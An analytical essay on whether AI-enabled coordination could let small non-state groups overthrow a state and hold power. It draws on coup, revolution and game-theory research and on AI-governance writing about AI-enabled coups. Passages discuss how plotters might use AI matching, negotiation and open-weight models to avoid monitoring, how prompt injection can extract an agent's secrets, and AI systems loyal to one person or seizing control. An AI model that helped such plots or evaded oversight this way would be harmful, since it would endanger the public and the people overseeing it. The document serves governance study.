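# AI, Small-Group Coordination and the State's Power to Deter: Could Non-State Actors Concentrate Power?

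## The claim and the terms it uses

Researchers in AI governance, the field that studies how societies should manage artificial intelligence, have begun to ask whether advanced AI could let a small group outside the government take power from a state and keep it. Governments are small compared with the populations they rule, yet most people in most countries never try to overthrow them. One reason is that challengers find it hard to organise in secret. Another is that the state has far more soldiers and weapons, so a challenge looks hopeless. If AI weakened both restraints at once, groups that today stay quiet or small might have a real chance of ruling.

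### The state and its monopoly on force

The standard definition of the state comes from the German sociologist Max Weber's lecture *Politics as a Vocation* (1919). Weber defined the state by its means because he held that its aims could not define it. In his definition, the people of a territory are a state if they successfully claim "the monopoly of the legitimate use of physical force" there.

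The monopoly covers only "legitimate" force. A burglar with a knife does not break it, because nobody thinks the burglar has a right to use force. A nightclub bouncer has some right to use force, but only as far as the state permits. The word "successfully" is needed because a state's claim to the monopoly can fail. Weber recalled that clans and many other groups once used force routinely. States acquired their monopoly at some point and can lose it.

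Weber argued that people obey partly because they believe a ruler's authority is legitimate. That belief may rest on tradition, on the ruler's extraordinary personal gifts (which Weber called charisma), or on the ruler holding office under valid law. People who obey for any of these reasons do so without weighing their odds in a fight. Weber added that rulers also need a staff, kept loyal by pay and social honour, and control over the material goods that violence requires. In a modern state, for example, tanks belong to the army rather than to their crews.

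That leaves the people who reject the state's authority and would lose little by its fall. Each can do almost nothing alone. To find allies, they must reveal their intentions to people who may inform on them, and even if they find enough allies, they still face a much stronger opponent. Some fight anyway. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) cites a count of 61 active armed conflicts involving at least one state in 2024, the most since the series began in 1946. So someone is always challenging the monopoly somewhere, though the great majority of people do not.

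### Challengers and their methods

A *non-state actor* is a person, group or company that holds no public office and commands no state forces. Mexico's drug cartels are one example. They have adopted new technology such as drones, and Kempkey and colleagues report that cartel drone attacks rose from 5 in 2020 to 233 in 2022. AI developers are a very different kind of non-state actor. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a study of how AI companies use their own systems internally, warns that these companies may acquire capabilities associated with sovereign states, such as advanced cyberweapons, without the democratic checks that bind a government.

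An *insider* already holds office or command in the state. Salou Djibo, the army officer who led the overthrow of Niger's president in February 2010, was one. Insiders and non-state actors are easy to confuse in writing about AI because a person can move from one group to the other. The head of an AI company is a non-state actor, but becomes an insider if a government appoints them to run a national AI project.

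There are several ways to bring down a government by force or pressure, and they make different demands on the people who try.

- A *coup* is an illegal seizure of state power by a small group. Djibo's soldiers captured President Mamadou Tandja and took over the government. One estimate puts the number of coup attempts between 1950 and 2010 at 457, of which about half succeeded.
- An *insurgency* is a long armed struggle by an organised group that starts outside the state and tries to wear it down. The FARC guerrillas fought the Colombian state from the 1960s until a peace agreement in 2016.
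- A *revolution* depends on mass participation. In Tunisia, weeks of street demonstrations drove out President Zine El Abidine Ben Ali in January 2011.

Real cases can mix these categories, as when an army removes a president whom crowds have already made unable to govern. A coup needs few people, but they are normally insiders who turn one part of the state against the rest. Insurgents start outside the state and usually need years. The worry about AI is that it could allow an unusual combination, a group as small as a coup's that starts as far outside the state as an insurgency's. The high success rate of past coups is weak evidence of how such a group would fare, because it would start without the barracks, radio networks and chain of command that past plotters relied on.

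*Coordination* means getting several people to act together when each wants to act only if enough others do. For example, ten officers may all favour a mutiny but stay in their quarters because none of them knows what the others will do. *AI-enabled coordination* is the use of AI to find partners, reach agreements, check that the parties keep them, or do work that would otherwise need more members. The definition includes the last use because needing fewer people is one way to solve a coordination problem. *Extreme power concentration*, by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, notes that the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak. The leaders of a project that size have to persuade many people that the work is at least acceptable, but they might not have to if AI systems did the work.

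### Deterrence

A state's superior force has most of its effect through deterrence, without being used. *Deterrence by punishment* prevents an act by threatening a penalty afterward, such as a life sentence for treason. *Deterrence by denial* makes the act unlikely to succeed, so that people don't attempt it. A loyal garrison around the presidential palace deters a coup in this way.

Punishment requires both *attribution* and *credibility*. Attribution means finding out who did something with enough confidence to act on it. A state that cannot tell who disabled its power grid cannot put anyone on trial. Credibility is the degree to which the threatened party believes that the threat would be carried out. Denial requires credibility but not attribution. The garrison will fire on attackers whose names it does not know, but if they have never heard of it, it may defeat them without having deterred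 them.

Seizing power also differs from other crimes in that those who succeed can appoint the judges, so only plotters who fail are punished for treason. The threat of punishment therefore deters plotters only to the extent that they doubt they will succeed.

### Power and its concentration

In *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Stead and Hobbs follow Weber in defining power as an actor's ability to secure the outcomes it favours, even when others resist. *Power concentration* means that few people can decide for many without needing their consent or help. A dictator who dissolves parliament and rules by decree no longer needs consent, but he still needs help, because his decrees have no effect if clerks ignore them and soldiers stay in barracks. AI might make the largest difference by reducing this dependence. Forethought, a research organisation, argues in *AI-Enabled Coups*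 (2025) that AI systems loyal to one person could replace the soldiers and officials on whom even dictators now rely.

Two more terms describe how power might become concentrated and stay that way. *Exclusive access* means that a few people can use AI capabilities that nobody else has, for instance when a company runs a powerful model internally without releasing it. *Lock-in* is an arrangement of power that can sustain itself for a very long time. A hereditary monarchy with no rivals left would be a weak example, because monarchs die and their heirs fight among themselves.

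Stead and Hobbs count power as extremely concentrated only once nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it, so their definition includes permanence. This suits their purpose of picking out the worst outcomes. But when judging an argument, it is better to treat concentration and permanence separately, because a small group could well take over a country and lose it again within a year.

### The five premises

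With these terms, the claim that AI could let non-state actors concentrate power comes apart into five premises:

1. Difficulty in coordinating is often what stops small groups from challenging a state.
2. AI lowers that difficulty more than it improves the state's ability to detect and respond.
3. The state's superior force then stops deterring these groups.
4. The groups that win gather power instead of scattering it.
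5. The result is hard to reverse.

Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) come close to the first half of this in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*. They discuss artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that matches or exceeds humans at every kind of decision-making. They suggest that as AGI capabilities spread, individuals and non-state actors could gain enough from them to weaken or overwhelm state authority. They also suggest that malicious actors could use AGI to coordinate large numbers of people who do not know what they are taking part in, for example in an AI-assisted coup.

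Other works contain parts of the second half. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) mentions that a non-state actor might build an automated military from scratch. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) warns that persuasive AI, surveillance and autonomous weapons could together allow small groups to lock in their control over society, perhaps permanently. These arguments concern what future systems might make possible. In April 2025, Forethought wrote that its own scenarios depended on AI far more capable than anything then available.

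Premise 2 is a comparison, so it could be false even if AI helped plotters enormously, provided it helped the police more. Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* describes tools that would help people find each other and negotiate and verify agreements in confidence. Forethought acknowledges that the same tools could serve crime rings and coup plots, but expects some versions to do more good than harm, partly because they would help the rest of society coordinate against such plots. There is little direct evidence either way. Kempkey and colleagues, writing about terrorism in August 2026, judged it a realistic possibility that AI-enabled coordination would raise the rate of attempts and of successes. They were less confident in this than in their judgements about other routes to attack, because they knew of no case in which AI had enabled a previously infeasible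 collaboration between groups.

The claim requires all five premises to be true, so their probabilities multiply. If each premise has a 70 per cent chance of being true if the earlier ones are true, the whole claim has about a 17 per cent chance (0.7⁵). These figures are only illustrative, but they show that a claim can be improbable even when each of its premises is plausible.

The outcome also depends on which step in the chain fails. If AI makes plotting easier but the state's force still deters, most of the new plots are never attempted. If deterrence also fails but the winners scatter power, the result is disorder, which may be terrible but is not a dictatorship. If a group gathers power but cannot hold it, the country has suffered something like an ordinary coup. Refuting the claim would not show that AI poses no danger of concentrated power, since that could happen without any challenge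 to the state, for example if a company grew rich enough to dictate policy.

### Three neighbouring threats

The claim overlaps with three better-known fears about AI. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, separates several of them in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, which distinguishes AI that pursues its own goals, people who use AI for destruction, and powerful actors who use it to seize power. The first fear is that AI systems will take control for themselves. The claim about non-state actors does not depend on this, and would hold even if every AI system did exactly what its operators asked. The second fear is that a ruler will turn AI against citizens, making the state too strong for its society. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) argues that governments are held back by the possibility that soldiers and police will refuse orders, and that an automated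 security apparatus would remove that limit. The claim instead concerns a state too weak to hold off its challengers. The third fear is of a one-off terrorist attack, which may kill great numbers of people without making the attackers any more able to govern.

The remedies for these threats can conflict. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* notes that keeping powerful AI in the hands of a few might reduce terrorism but worsen inequalities of power if governments and corporations misused it.

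Much of the writing on AI and coups also falls partly outside the claim because it covers people who are already part of the state. Amodei's third category includes dictators as well as rogue companies, and *AI-Enabled Coups* names leaders of frontier AI projects, heads of state and military officials as the most likely to stage a coup. Even a sound argument that AI would help a president overthrow a constitution may be little evidence that it would help a militia or a company seize power.

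### Why a weaker state need not mean concentrated power

The fourth step is the most puzzling. Even if AI helps small groups to organise and states lose their ability to deter them, one group will not necessarily end up in charge. Bullock and colleagues, whose paper is otherwise the closest to the claim, fear that empowered non-state actors would bring about an "absent Leviathan", a state too weak to govern the groups within it. They contrast this with a "despotic Leviathan", a state that society is too weak to restrain. Militias, companies and criminal networks might each control a district or an industry, with none able to command the others, and power would then be more dispersed than before.

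Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* argues that if everyone had AI capable of helping with a coup, a small group would still find it hard to take over a country, because different actors could keep each other in check. The danger it describes comes from exclusive access. But premise 2 is easiest to believe when AI is widely available, so that many groups can organise that could not before. Every successful group would then have rivals with the same tools. Premise 4 therefore needs a separate argument for why one group would come out ahead of all the others that the same technology has strengthened.

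## Why coordination limits challenges to a state

Social scientists have offered several explanations for why people who want a government gone fail to act together. Some of the difficulties they describe hardly affect small groups, which matters for premise 1, the claim that difficulty in coordinating often stops small groups from challenging a state.

### Free riding

*The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), by the economist Mancur Olson, gives the best-known account of why a group can fail to act even when every member wants the same result. If a revolt replaces a bad government with a better one, everyone in the country benefits, including the people who stayed at home. Only the rebels risk prison or death, and one more rebel barely changes the odds of success. A person who cares only about their own gains therefore does best by staying at home and hoping that others fight, which economists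 call *free riding*.

Small groups suffer less from the free-rider problem. Suppose an action costs $50 to whoever takes it and brings the group $1,000, shared equally. In a group of 10, each member gains $100, so any one of them would act alone. In a group of 1,000, each gains $1 and nobody acts. Olson added that members of a small group notice when someone shirks, and that a few people can reach an agreement more easily than many. Large groups usually need *selective incentives*, which are rewards or penalties that depend on whether a person took part, such as the land a rebel army promises to its fighters.

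*Rational Revolutions* (Wintrobe, 2003) applies Olson's argument to revolution and addresses the objection that revolutions do occur. One reply is that people are less selfish than the argument assumes. *Collective Procrastination and Protest Cycles* (Gieczewski and Kocak, 2023) models citizens who care somewhat about others and may protest to change the outcome even if they gain nothing themselves. A tiny chance of changing the outcome can be worth a risk if millions of people would benefit. In this model, a change in what people expect of the future can be enough to start a revolt.

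Olson's argument is in tension with premise 1. A dozen friends who want to topple a government have little trouble with free riding, but they are too few to threaten it alone. They need to recruit strangers or get people outside the group, above all soldiers, to stand aside, and coordination becomes hard when they try to do either.

### Knowing what others will do

People who are willing to act may still fail because each is unsure when and where the others will act. Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied bargaining and nuclear strategy, explored this problem in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). He asked people where and when they would go to meet someone in New York City if the two had made no arrangement. Most chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. Schelling called such choices *focal points*, options that stand out enough for each person to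 expect the others to pick them.

He thought that mobs rely on focal points too. The authorities can find and remove a leader, so a crowd without one needs an incident that convinces everyone that others will act too. In Leipzig in 1989, the focal point was a weekly church service. People who wanted to protest against the East German government knew that others would gather after Monday prayers at St Nicholas Church, so nobody had to organise a meeting.

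The police also knew about this focal point. Focal points work because everybody knows about them, so they are useful to a crowd too large to arrest but almost useless to a dozen plotters, whom the police could arrest.

A small group can still try to prompt a large one to act. *Regime Change and Revolutionary Entrepreneurs* (Bueno de Mesquita, 2010) models a revolutionary vanguard that uses violence to change how widespread the public believes opposition is. The model has one equilibrium (a set of choices that nobody wants to change, given everyone else's) in which a revolution may happen and another in which it certainly will not. The vanguard's chances therefore depend partly on expectations it does not control.

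### Hidden opposition

Those expectations can be badly wrong. The economist Timur Kuran coined the term *preference falsification* for publicly supporting something one privately rejects. Kuran (1989) explains in *Sparks and prairie fires* that people hide their dislike of a government as long as the opposition looks weak. In doing so, they make the opposition look even weaker and mislead the government, foreign observers and each other.

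Kuran's theory resembles an older model of crowds, from Granovetter's *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). In that model, each person has a *threshold*, the share of others who must join before that person does. The risk to each rioter falls as a riot grows, so cautious people have higher thresholds than bold people.

Kuran later illustrated the idea with a society of ten people, in which a small change in one person's threshold brings down the government. The ten thresholds, in per cent, are 0, 20, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80 and 100. The first person protests regardless of the others, which brings the opposition to 10 per cent. Nobody else has a threshold that low, so the protest stops there. But if an unpleasant encounter with an official lowers the second person's threshold from 20 to 10, she joins too. That raises the opposition to 20 per cent, which brings in the third person,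 and so on until nine of the ten are protesting. The tenth, whose threshold is 100, stays loyal.

A more discontented group can be less likely to mobilise. Macy and Evtushenko point out that if a person's threshold is the number of others who must act before they will, a hundred people with thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99 will all mobilise, while a keener group in which nobody is willing to go first will not.

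In his 1989 paper, Kuran also assumed that people weigh the rewards of siding with the popular party against the discomfort of lying about their views. He compared several imaginary societies. In the four below, nobody openly opposes the government at the start.

| Society | Expected opposition needed to start a bandwagon | Where the bandwagon ends |
|---|---|---|
| Few people privately favour the opposition | No level is enough | No bandwagon |
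| More people privately favour it | Over 50% | 80% |
| The opposition can also reward its supporters better | Over 20% | 100% |
| Private support then grows further | Over 15% | 100% |

These societies would look the same to an outsider. In the last, a fifth of the population fully supports the opposition's programme, yet nobody acts. A foreign backer's money could explain the difference between the second and third rows, since it would let the opposition reward its supporters.

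Kuran's main evidence is that revolutions come as a surprise. In September 1977, sixteen months before the Iranian monarchy ended, a CIA study found the Shah's position very secure. Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution from exile, told close associates in the spring of 1978 that the Shah would survive. Even Lenin, speaking in Switzerland only weeks before the Tsar fell in 1917, predicted that his own generation would die before the revolution came. Kuran also cites a study of France between 1830 and 1960 that found no correlation between mass discontent and collective violence, which is a problem for theories that grievance alone produces revolt.

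This evidence is suggestive but incomplete. Kuran chose to study only revolutions that nobody anticipated, so his cases cannot show how often hidden opposition builds up and nothing happens. Private preferences are also hard to observe. The survey *The Logic of Revolutions* gives this as the reason revolutions are so hard to foresee, but it also makes the theory hard to refute, because after any surprising revolt one can say that people must have been hiding their views. *When Do Institutions Suddenly Collapse?* (2019) used simulated populations to test whether the theory can explain why cascades are possible but rare. A simulation can check that the theory is logically consistent, but not that real people behave that way.

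The theory also concerns mass revolutions, and Kuran's definition excludes coups that lack popular participation. But his model gives people different weights, so a lieutenant stationed in the capital counts for more than a peasant in a remote village. In the model, a small but influential share of the population can therefore carry out a revolution by itself.

### How weak must a regime be to fall?

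Threshold models show how a revolt can spread but not how strong a government must be to survive one. *Global games*, which are coordination games where each player sees the situation slightly differently, give a more exact answer. Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin used one in 1998 to study speculative attacks on currencies, and *Dynamic Global Games of Regime Change* (Angeletos, Hellwig and Pavan, 2007) extended the approach to attacks that can recur over time.

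In the basic game, a regime has strength θ (theta) and falls if the share of people who join an attack reaches θ. Anyone who joins loses c, a number between 0 and 1, and gains 1 if the regime falls, so they end up with 1 − c if the attack succeeds and −c if it fails. Anyone who stays at home gets 0.

Suppose first that everyone knows θ exactly. If θ is above 1, the regime survives even if everybody joins, and if θ is zero or less, it falls even if nobody does. For values in between, the outcome depends on what people expect. If they expect each other to join, they all join and the regime falls, but if they expect each other to stay at home, they all do and it survives. The model doesn't determine which will happen.

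Suppose instead that each person sees only a private, slightly inaccurate estimate of θ, and there is no public information. This removes the ambiguity, and the regime falls whenever θ is below 1 − c.

People join a challenge if their estimate of the regime's strength is below some cutoff. The weaker the regime, the more people have estimates below it, and the more join. So there is one critical strength, θ*, at which just enough people join to bring the regime down, and every weaker regime falls too.

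A woman whose estimate lies exactly at the cutoff is indifferent between joining and staying at home. Joining costs her c and wins her 1 if the regime falls, so she must think the regime will fall with probability c.

She can also work out that probability another way. Without public information, she doesn't know how her estimate ranks among other people's, so as far as she can tell, the share of people with lower estimates is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. Those people are exactly the ones who join, and the regime falls if they make up at least θ* of the population. The probability of this is 1 − θ*. Both calculations must give the same answer, so 1 − θ* = c, and θ* = 1 − c.

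If the cost of joining, c, is 0.8, only regimes weaker than 0.2 fall. If c drops to 0.5, the cutoff rises to 0.5. A regime with strength 0.4 would then fall, even though it has as many soldiers as before and is just as popular. It falls because each person risks a little less by joining and knows that everyone else does too. This result is the clearest theoretical support for premise 1, and any AI tool that made taking part less risky would lower c.

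But the model makes some assumptions that favour this result. It assumes that only people who join receive the prize, which removes Olson's free-rider problem. That is reasonable for plotters who expect to become ministers, but much less so for a crowd that wants cleaner government. It also assumes that people are more willing to join when they expect more others to do so, whereas at least one field study of protesters found the opposite. Finally, the model concerns the share of a whole population that joins. Twenty people are a tiny share of a country of millions, so the model applies to such a group only if it can recruit many others, or if the "population" is a smaller body such as an officer corps.

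### Public news and propaganda

Public information changes the result because it affects both what people believe about the regime and what they believe others know. Someone who hears a broadcast about a mutiny, for example, learns that the regime is weaker than she thought and that everyone else has heard the same news.

For example, suppose the cost is 0.5 and a public report is added, and that errors in both the report and each person's private estimate follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. If the regime's reported strength is 0.5, the cutoff stays at 0.5. If the reported strength is 1, the cutoff drops to about 0.22, and if it is 0, the cutoff rises to about 0.78. A regime whose true strength is 0.4 would therefore survive if its reported strength were 1 and fall if it were 0.

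When public information is precise enough relative to private information, the model again has more than one possible outcome. Let α be the precision of the public information and β the precision of the private information, where precision is one divided by the variance of the errors. The model is guaranteed to have a single outcome only if β is at least α²/(2π). If β is lower, expectations can settle on either revolt or quiet, and Schelling's focal points matter again.

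Time has a similar effect. When a regime survives an attack, everyone learns that it is not among the weakest. Angeletos, Hellwig and Pavan (2004), in *Information Dynamics and Equilibrium Multiplicity in Global Games of Regime Change*, show that this shared knowledge can bring back multiple outcomes even where the one-shot game has only one. In the published version, they find that a regime's underlying strength may predict whether it eventually falls, but not when or after how many attacks. Calm and dangerous periods can alternate while its strength stays the same.

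Governments also try to shape what people believe. *Information Manipulation, Coordination, and Regime Change* (Edmond, 2013) models propaganda that makes a regime seem stronger than it is. Citizens in the model know about the propaganda and discount it, but they cannot tell exactly by how much, because a fragile regime can imitate a solid one. If the number of news sources is fixed, making each source much more precise can help the regime. Adding sources tends to hurt it, unless the regime can control many sources almost as easily as a few.

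A government can also visibly prepare for a revolt, for instance by raising the penalties for rebellion. Lukyanov (2025), in *The Welfare Effects of Policy Signalling in a Regime Change Game*, finds that when citizens' private information is relatively poor, such a move helps a policymaker in a strong position and harms one in a weak position.

### The secrecy problem

Crowds benefit when everyone knows what is about to happen, but a small group's plot usually fails if the government finds out. The models of mass revolt leave out the difficulty of coordinating in secret.

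Suppose that each member of a plot independently has a 2 per cent chance of giving it away, by carelessness or on purpose. A plot with n members then stays secret with probability 0.98ⁿ, which is about 82 per cent for 10 people, 50 per cent for 34 and 13 per cent for 100. If the 2 per cent is a monthly risk, extra months reduce the chance of secrecy in the same way as extra members, and a ten-person plot that takes six months to prepare has about a 30 per cent chance of staying secret.

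The 2 per cent figure is invented, and independence is a strong assumption. Leaks in real plots tend to cluster. If the police break one cell, they may learn about several others, and if a movement has no informers, every member is safer. For the same average risk per person, clustering makes a large plot more likely to stay secret than the formula suggests. Recruitment makes it less likely, because plotters approach their most trusted friends first, so the fiftieth recruit is probably a bigger risk than the fifth.

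The English Gunpowder Plot of 1605 had only thirteen known members. It failed after an anonymous letter warned Lord Monteagle to stay away from the opening of Parliament and he passed the letter to the government.

A plot small enough to stay hidden is therefore usually too small to defeat an army, and each new member who strengthens it also makes it easier to discover. Technology that let fewer people do the same work would ease this conflict between secrecy and strength by reducing n, the number of people a plot needs. Military plotters have long dealt with it differently, by keeping the plot small until they act and winning over everyone else once secrecy no longer matters.

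### Coups as coordination games

The political scientist Naunihal Singh argues in *Seizing Power* (2014) that this second stage explains why some coups succeed and others fail. Most officers learn of a coup only once it has started. They usually badly want to avoid a bloody fight with other units of their own army and to end up on the winning side, so each tries to guess what the others will do. The plotters' main task is to convince everyone that they have already won, which is why they so often head for the radio station. Officers who believe the plotters have won will go along with them, and the coup then succeeds.

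Singh contrasts this with two other views. One treats a coup as a battle, which the side with more firepower wins. The other treats it as something like an election, in which officers choose sides based on their grievances and political sympathies, and the more popular side wins.

Singh's evidence comes from a dataset of 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000, about 300 hours of interviews with participants, and detailed studies of Ghana's many coups and the failed Soviet coup of August 1991. In the dataset, attempts led by top commanders succeeded most often and attempts from the lower ranks least often. He attributes this to the different ways each group can shape expectations. A general can summon other commanders to a meeting and speak as though the matter is settled, while a sergeant has to capture a broadcasting station before anyone will listen.

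The finding about rank is weaker evidence than it looks, because generals also command more troops and so the battle view predicts the same pattern. The Soviet case separates the two views better. The plotters included the defence minister and the head of the KGB, and on paper they had overwhelming force, but they failed to control what people saw. The acting president's hands shook at a televised press conference, and the state evening news showed Boris Yeltsin, the president of the Russian republic, defying the coup from the top of a tank. Commanders hesitated, and the coup collapsed within three days. Military strength cannot easily explain the collapse. Officers' sympathies might, since some were unwilling to fire on civilians whatever they thought the others would do.

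Two features of Singh's evidence limit how far it supports premise 1. His dataset contains only attempted coups, so it can explain why attempts succeed or fail but provides little evidence about plots that people abandoned or never began. Nearly all the plotters were also insiders whom officers could expect their colleagues to obey. A militia leader or company executive could not count on officers having that expectation.

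Jerry Rawlings of Ghana is a borderline case between insider and outsider. The government had retired him from the air force before he took power on 31 December 1981 with a small group of soldiers and a radio broadcast. But he had ruled the country for several months in 1979, and many soldiers still admired him.

### When arms or support were the limit

In the global game, a regime with θ above 1 survives even if everybody joins the attack. Many historical cases look like this, with challengers who organised well but still lost.

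In February 1848, crowds in Paris brought down the French monarchy within days. In June, Parisian workers rose again after the new republican government closed the public workshops that employed them. This time the army kept its discipline, and volunteers from the provinces rushed to the capital by train to fight the rebels. The workers acted together, but their opponents did too and outnumbered them. The government crushed the rising within five days, and about ten thousand people were killed or wounded.

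Hungarians organised a national uprising within days in October 1956 and briefly had a government on their side. The Soviet army then invaded with a force they could not match. The Tamil Tigers, a separatist group in Sri Lanka, were better organised than almost any other non-state actor of recent decades. They governed territory, collected taxes and ran a navy and a small air wing, but the Sri Lankan army destroyed them in 2009.

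Outside help may have decided who won in Russia. In *Understanding the timing and outcome of the Russian Revolution*, Dempster, Ekelund and Thornton (2023) argue that foreign financial and military intervention enabled Lenin's unlikely victory. The effects of foreign money and coordination are hard to separate, because money also pays for newspapers and full-time organisers. Still, if the paper is right, an equally skilled movement without foreign backing would probably have lost.

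Che Guevara's last campaign is the closest of these cases to the small group in premise 1. In 1966 he went to Bolivia to start a revolution that would spread across South America, and he gathered about fifty fighters. They were committed, experienced and few enough to have little trouble with free riding, but they lacked local support. Guevara noted repeatedly in his diary that the peasants were not joining, and some of them informed on him to the army, which captured and killed him in October 1967. Better communications might have helped him reach more villages, but the villagers he did reach had not wanted to join.

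## How AI could help small groups coordinate

AI could help a small group act together in three ways. People could use it to find allies and make agreements with them. They could give AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, work that would otherwise need more members. AI agents could also coordinate with each other, and no human group would need to be in charge.

### Tools that help people agree

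Forethought gives two reasons to expect AI to make agreements easier. An AI system can read and compare far more material than a human go-between. And if the system were secure enough, people could tell it things they would never tell a person who might repeat them. Forethought did not design its tools for plotters, so working out how plotters would use them takes some extrapolation.

A *facilitation* tool would interview each member of a group in private, draft a proposal, collect objections and redraft until everyone could accept it. Group discussion would take less time and effort, and Forethought imagines the tool working for groups of 3 to 300 people. Forethought considers this fairly feasible because a system called the Habermas Machine did something similar in 2024.

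Researchers at Google DeepMind tested an AI mediator called the Habermas Machine on more than 5,000 people in Britain. Members of a small group each wrote down an opinion on a political question. A language model then drafted several group statements, a second model predicted how each member would rank them, and the system used those rankings to choose one. Members criticised the chosen statement and the system revised it. Participants preferred the results to statements by human mediators, and their groups were less divided afterwards. But these people risked nothing by being honest, whereas officers thinking about a mutiny would have to worry about who else might read their answers.

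Forethought also suggests tools that gather information anonymously and show a group what its members already agree on. In a dictatorship, such a tool could undo the preference falsification that Kuran described, because people would learn how many others secretly share their views. This knowledge would help a crowd much more than a dozen plotters. Forethought thinks facilitation has little potential for misuse if done openly.

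*Automated negotiation* would help people bargain when each side hides what it would accept. Each party would have an AI delegate, and a neutral AI mediator would hear everyone's secrets and look for a deal without revealing them. Forethought sees harder problems here, because nobody yet knows how to make such a system secure enough for high stakes or ensure that a delegate serves its user's real interests instead of just pleasing them. There is also a mathematical limit, because people will sometimes gain by lying to the mediator. If a seller would accept $80 for a bicycle and a buyer would pay $100, each might get a better price by naming a less generous figure, but if both exaggerate too much, there is no sale.

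AI agents can already bargain over simple deals. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro et al., 2025) describes a competition in which people wrote instructions for AI negotiators. The agents then held more than 100,000 negotiations with each other, and warmer agents tended to do better. Some entrants used *prompt injection*, planting instructions in a message so that the other side's AI would follow them. If a plotter's agent knew the names of his allies, the other side could use prompt injection to make it reveal them.

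*Arbitration* tools would settle disputes cheaply, so people would no longer avoid deals for fear of an expensive one. An AI judge would read the contract, collect evidence from both sides and release money held in escrow. Forethought says current models can do basic versions of most of these steps. But they handle conflicting evidence about real events badly, and nobody can yet prove that such a judge is neutral. The rulings would also need courts or self-enforcing contracts to enforce them. Plotters can't sue each other, so they would have to rely on self-enforcing contracts.

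Bullock and colleagues expect AGI to make such contracts much more sophisticated. They describe *commitment devices*, which bind people to future actions, and suggest that AI agents could handle the research, negotiation and enforcement that now make many agreements too expensive. For instance, a factory and two hundred neighbours might agree on a payment for noise without waiting for a regulator to set one rule for everybody.

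A plot also depends on promises, but of a kind that software can't enforce. A colonel may join only if the plot's leader promises to make him defence minister, or not to arrest him later. Software can hold money in escrow, but once the plotters win, their leader controls the police and can break these promises. Commitment devices would help much more if the government ran on software that obeyed the plotters' agreement, but no government works that way today.

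*Background networking* would help people find each other. An AI system would use sources such as social media posts, emails and chatbot logs to build a private profile of what each user wants, then search other people's profiles and suggest promising matches. Forethought thinks this is already technically feasible, but sees a difficult choice about privacy. Companies and governments can use the data for surveillance if it is widely available, but criminals can use it to find partners if it is completely private.

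Small groups of plotters lack a safe way to find strangers who would join them, and this tool comes closer than the others to providing one. It would be much less safe if the police could join too, because an undercover officer could register as a discontented soldier and wait for a match.

*Confidential verification* would let people check that others are keeping an agreement without seeing their secrets. An AI auditor would review one side's records, answer questions both sides had agreed on, then delete the data. Forethought considers this technologically difficult because the most useful versions would need very high reliability. It suggests starting with tasks such as financial audits.

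Plotters would most want to verify that none of them was talking to the police. An AI auditor might check a member's messages, but it would have no record of a conversation in a parked car. The members would also have to hand over evidence of the plot to a single system, and anyone who broke into that system could expose them all.

### Would safer designs keep plotters out?

Forethought wants people to develop what it calls *defence-favoured* versions of some of these tools, despite the risk of coup plots and price-fixing. These versions are designed to help society protect itself more than they help those who would harm it.

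Forethought supports building AI coordination tools partly because better coordination may be close to necessary for handling advanced AI safely. For instance, competing AI companies might all prefer to slow down but be unable to agree to do so. Forethought also thinks somebody will almost certainly build these tools anyway, so people who start early and worry about misuse can influence which versions spread. It admits that it does not know which designs are best and has seen no convincing analysis of the question.

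Some of Forethought's proposals are more directly defensive. One would let AI systems compare an institution's internal records with its public claims. Forethought's example is the British Post Office, whose faulty Horizon computer system led to hundreds of wrongful prosecutions. Such a check might have prevented them. Another proposal, *charter tech*, would look for weaknesses in constitutions and voting rules. Because plotters could exploit the weaknesses it finds as well as reformers repair them, Forethought wants it to be widely available.

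The plan depends on who chooses how the tools are designed. Companies will sell tools for facilitation, negotiation, arbitration and networking because customers will pay for them, and some customers will pay extra for secrecy. Forethought expects governments and the wider public to adopt coordination tools more slowly. It also thinks confidential verification and public oversight may need government or charitable money because their benefits are spread across society, so some of the most protective tools may arrive last.

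Plotters would avoid any product that keeps records or reports suspicious requests. How much this hinders them depends on the tool. A matching service is useful only if many people have joined it, so a few plotters cannot build their own, and the rules of the large public services would matter a great deal. A negotiation tool needs only the people who are negotiating, and they could run it on their own computer with an *open-weight* model (one that anyone can download), so no company could watch them.

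People who trust each other enough to plan a coup on a shared computer have already overcome much of the difficulty of coordinating. Safer design would therefore be most effective at limiting plotters' ability to find partners, which is where they need the most help. The danger is that companies will build matching services with strong secrecy and weak screening before anyone has agreed on what a safer version looks like.

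### Replacing members with AI

AI could also reduce the number of people a group needs, and with it the number of possible informers.

Kempkey and colleagues describe a simple version of this in their discussion of terrorism. An AI system can answer follow-up questions without adding a person to the plot. A printed manual cannot answer questions or adapt its advice, and although a human adviser can do both, each conversation may expose the plan to an informer or to surveillance.

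AI agents could do a group's work as well as advise it. Bullock and colleagues imagine "AI-native" organisations that use hundreds or thousands of agents to coordinate people and other agents. A political movement needs translators, bookkeepers, researchers and propagandists, and AI can already do part of their work. If it could do nearly all of it, a dozen people might run an organisation that once needed several hundred.

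However, the company that runs the AI service might report the plot. Suppose it monitors the service and has a 20 per cent chance of noticing and reporting a plot. If each member has a 2 per cent chance of giving the plot away, as in the earlier example, using the service would be as risky as admitting eleven more members. The plotters would gain only if the AI replaced more than eleven people, or if they could use a model that nobody monitored.

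Much of the work also remains physical. Kempkey and colleagues say planning advice does not remove the barriers of obtaining materials, building equipment and getting it into place unnoticed. They point out that bomb-making manuals were freely available for decades without causing a surge in sophisticated attacks. They think AI agents could narrow the gap between planning and action but are weakest at the last step, acting in a guarded physical place.

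Seizing a government requires still more from people, who have to occupy the ministries, face the crowds and persuade the army to stay in its barracks. In Singh's account of coups, generals could win over other commanders because those commanders expected each other to obey. An AI system could draft a general's speech, but it would lack the rank that helped create that expectation.

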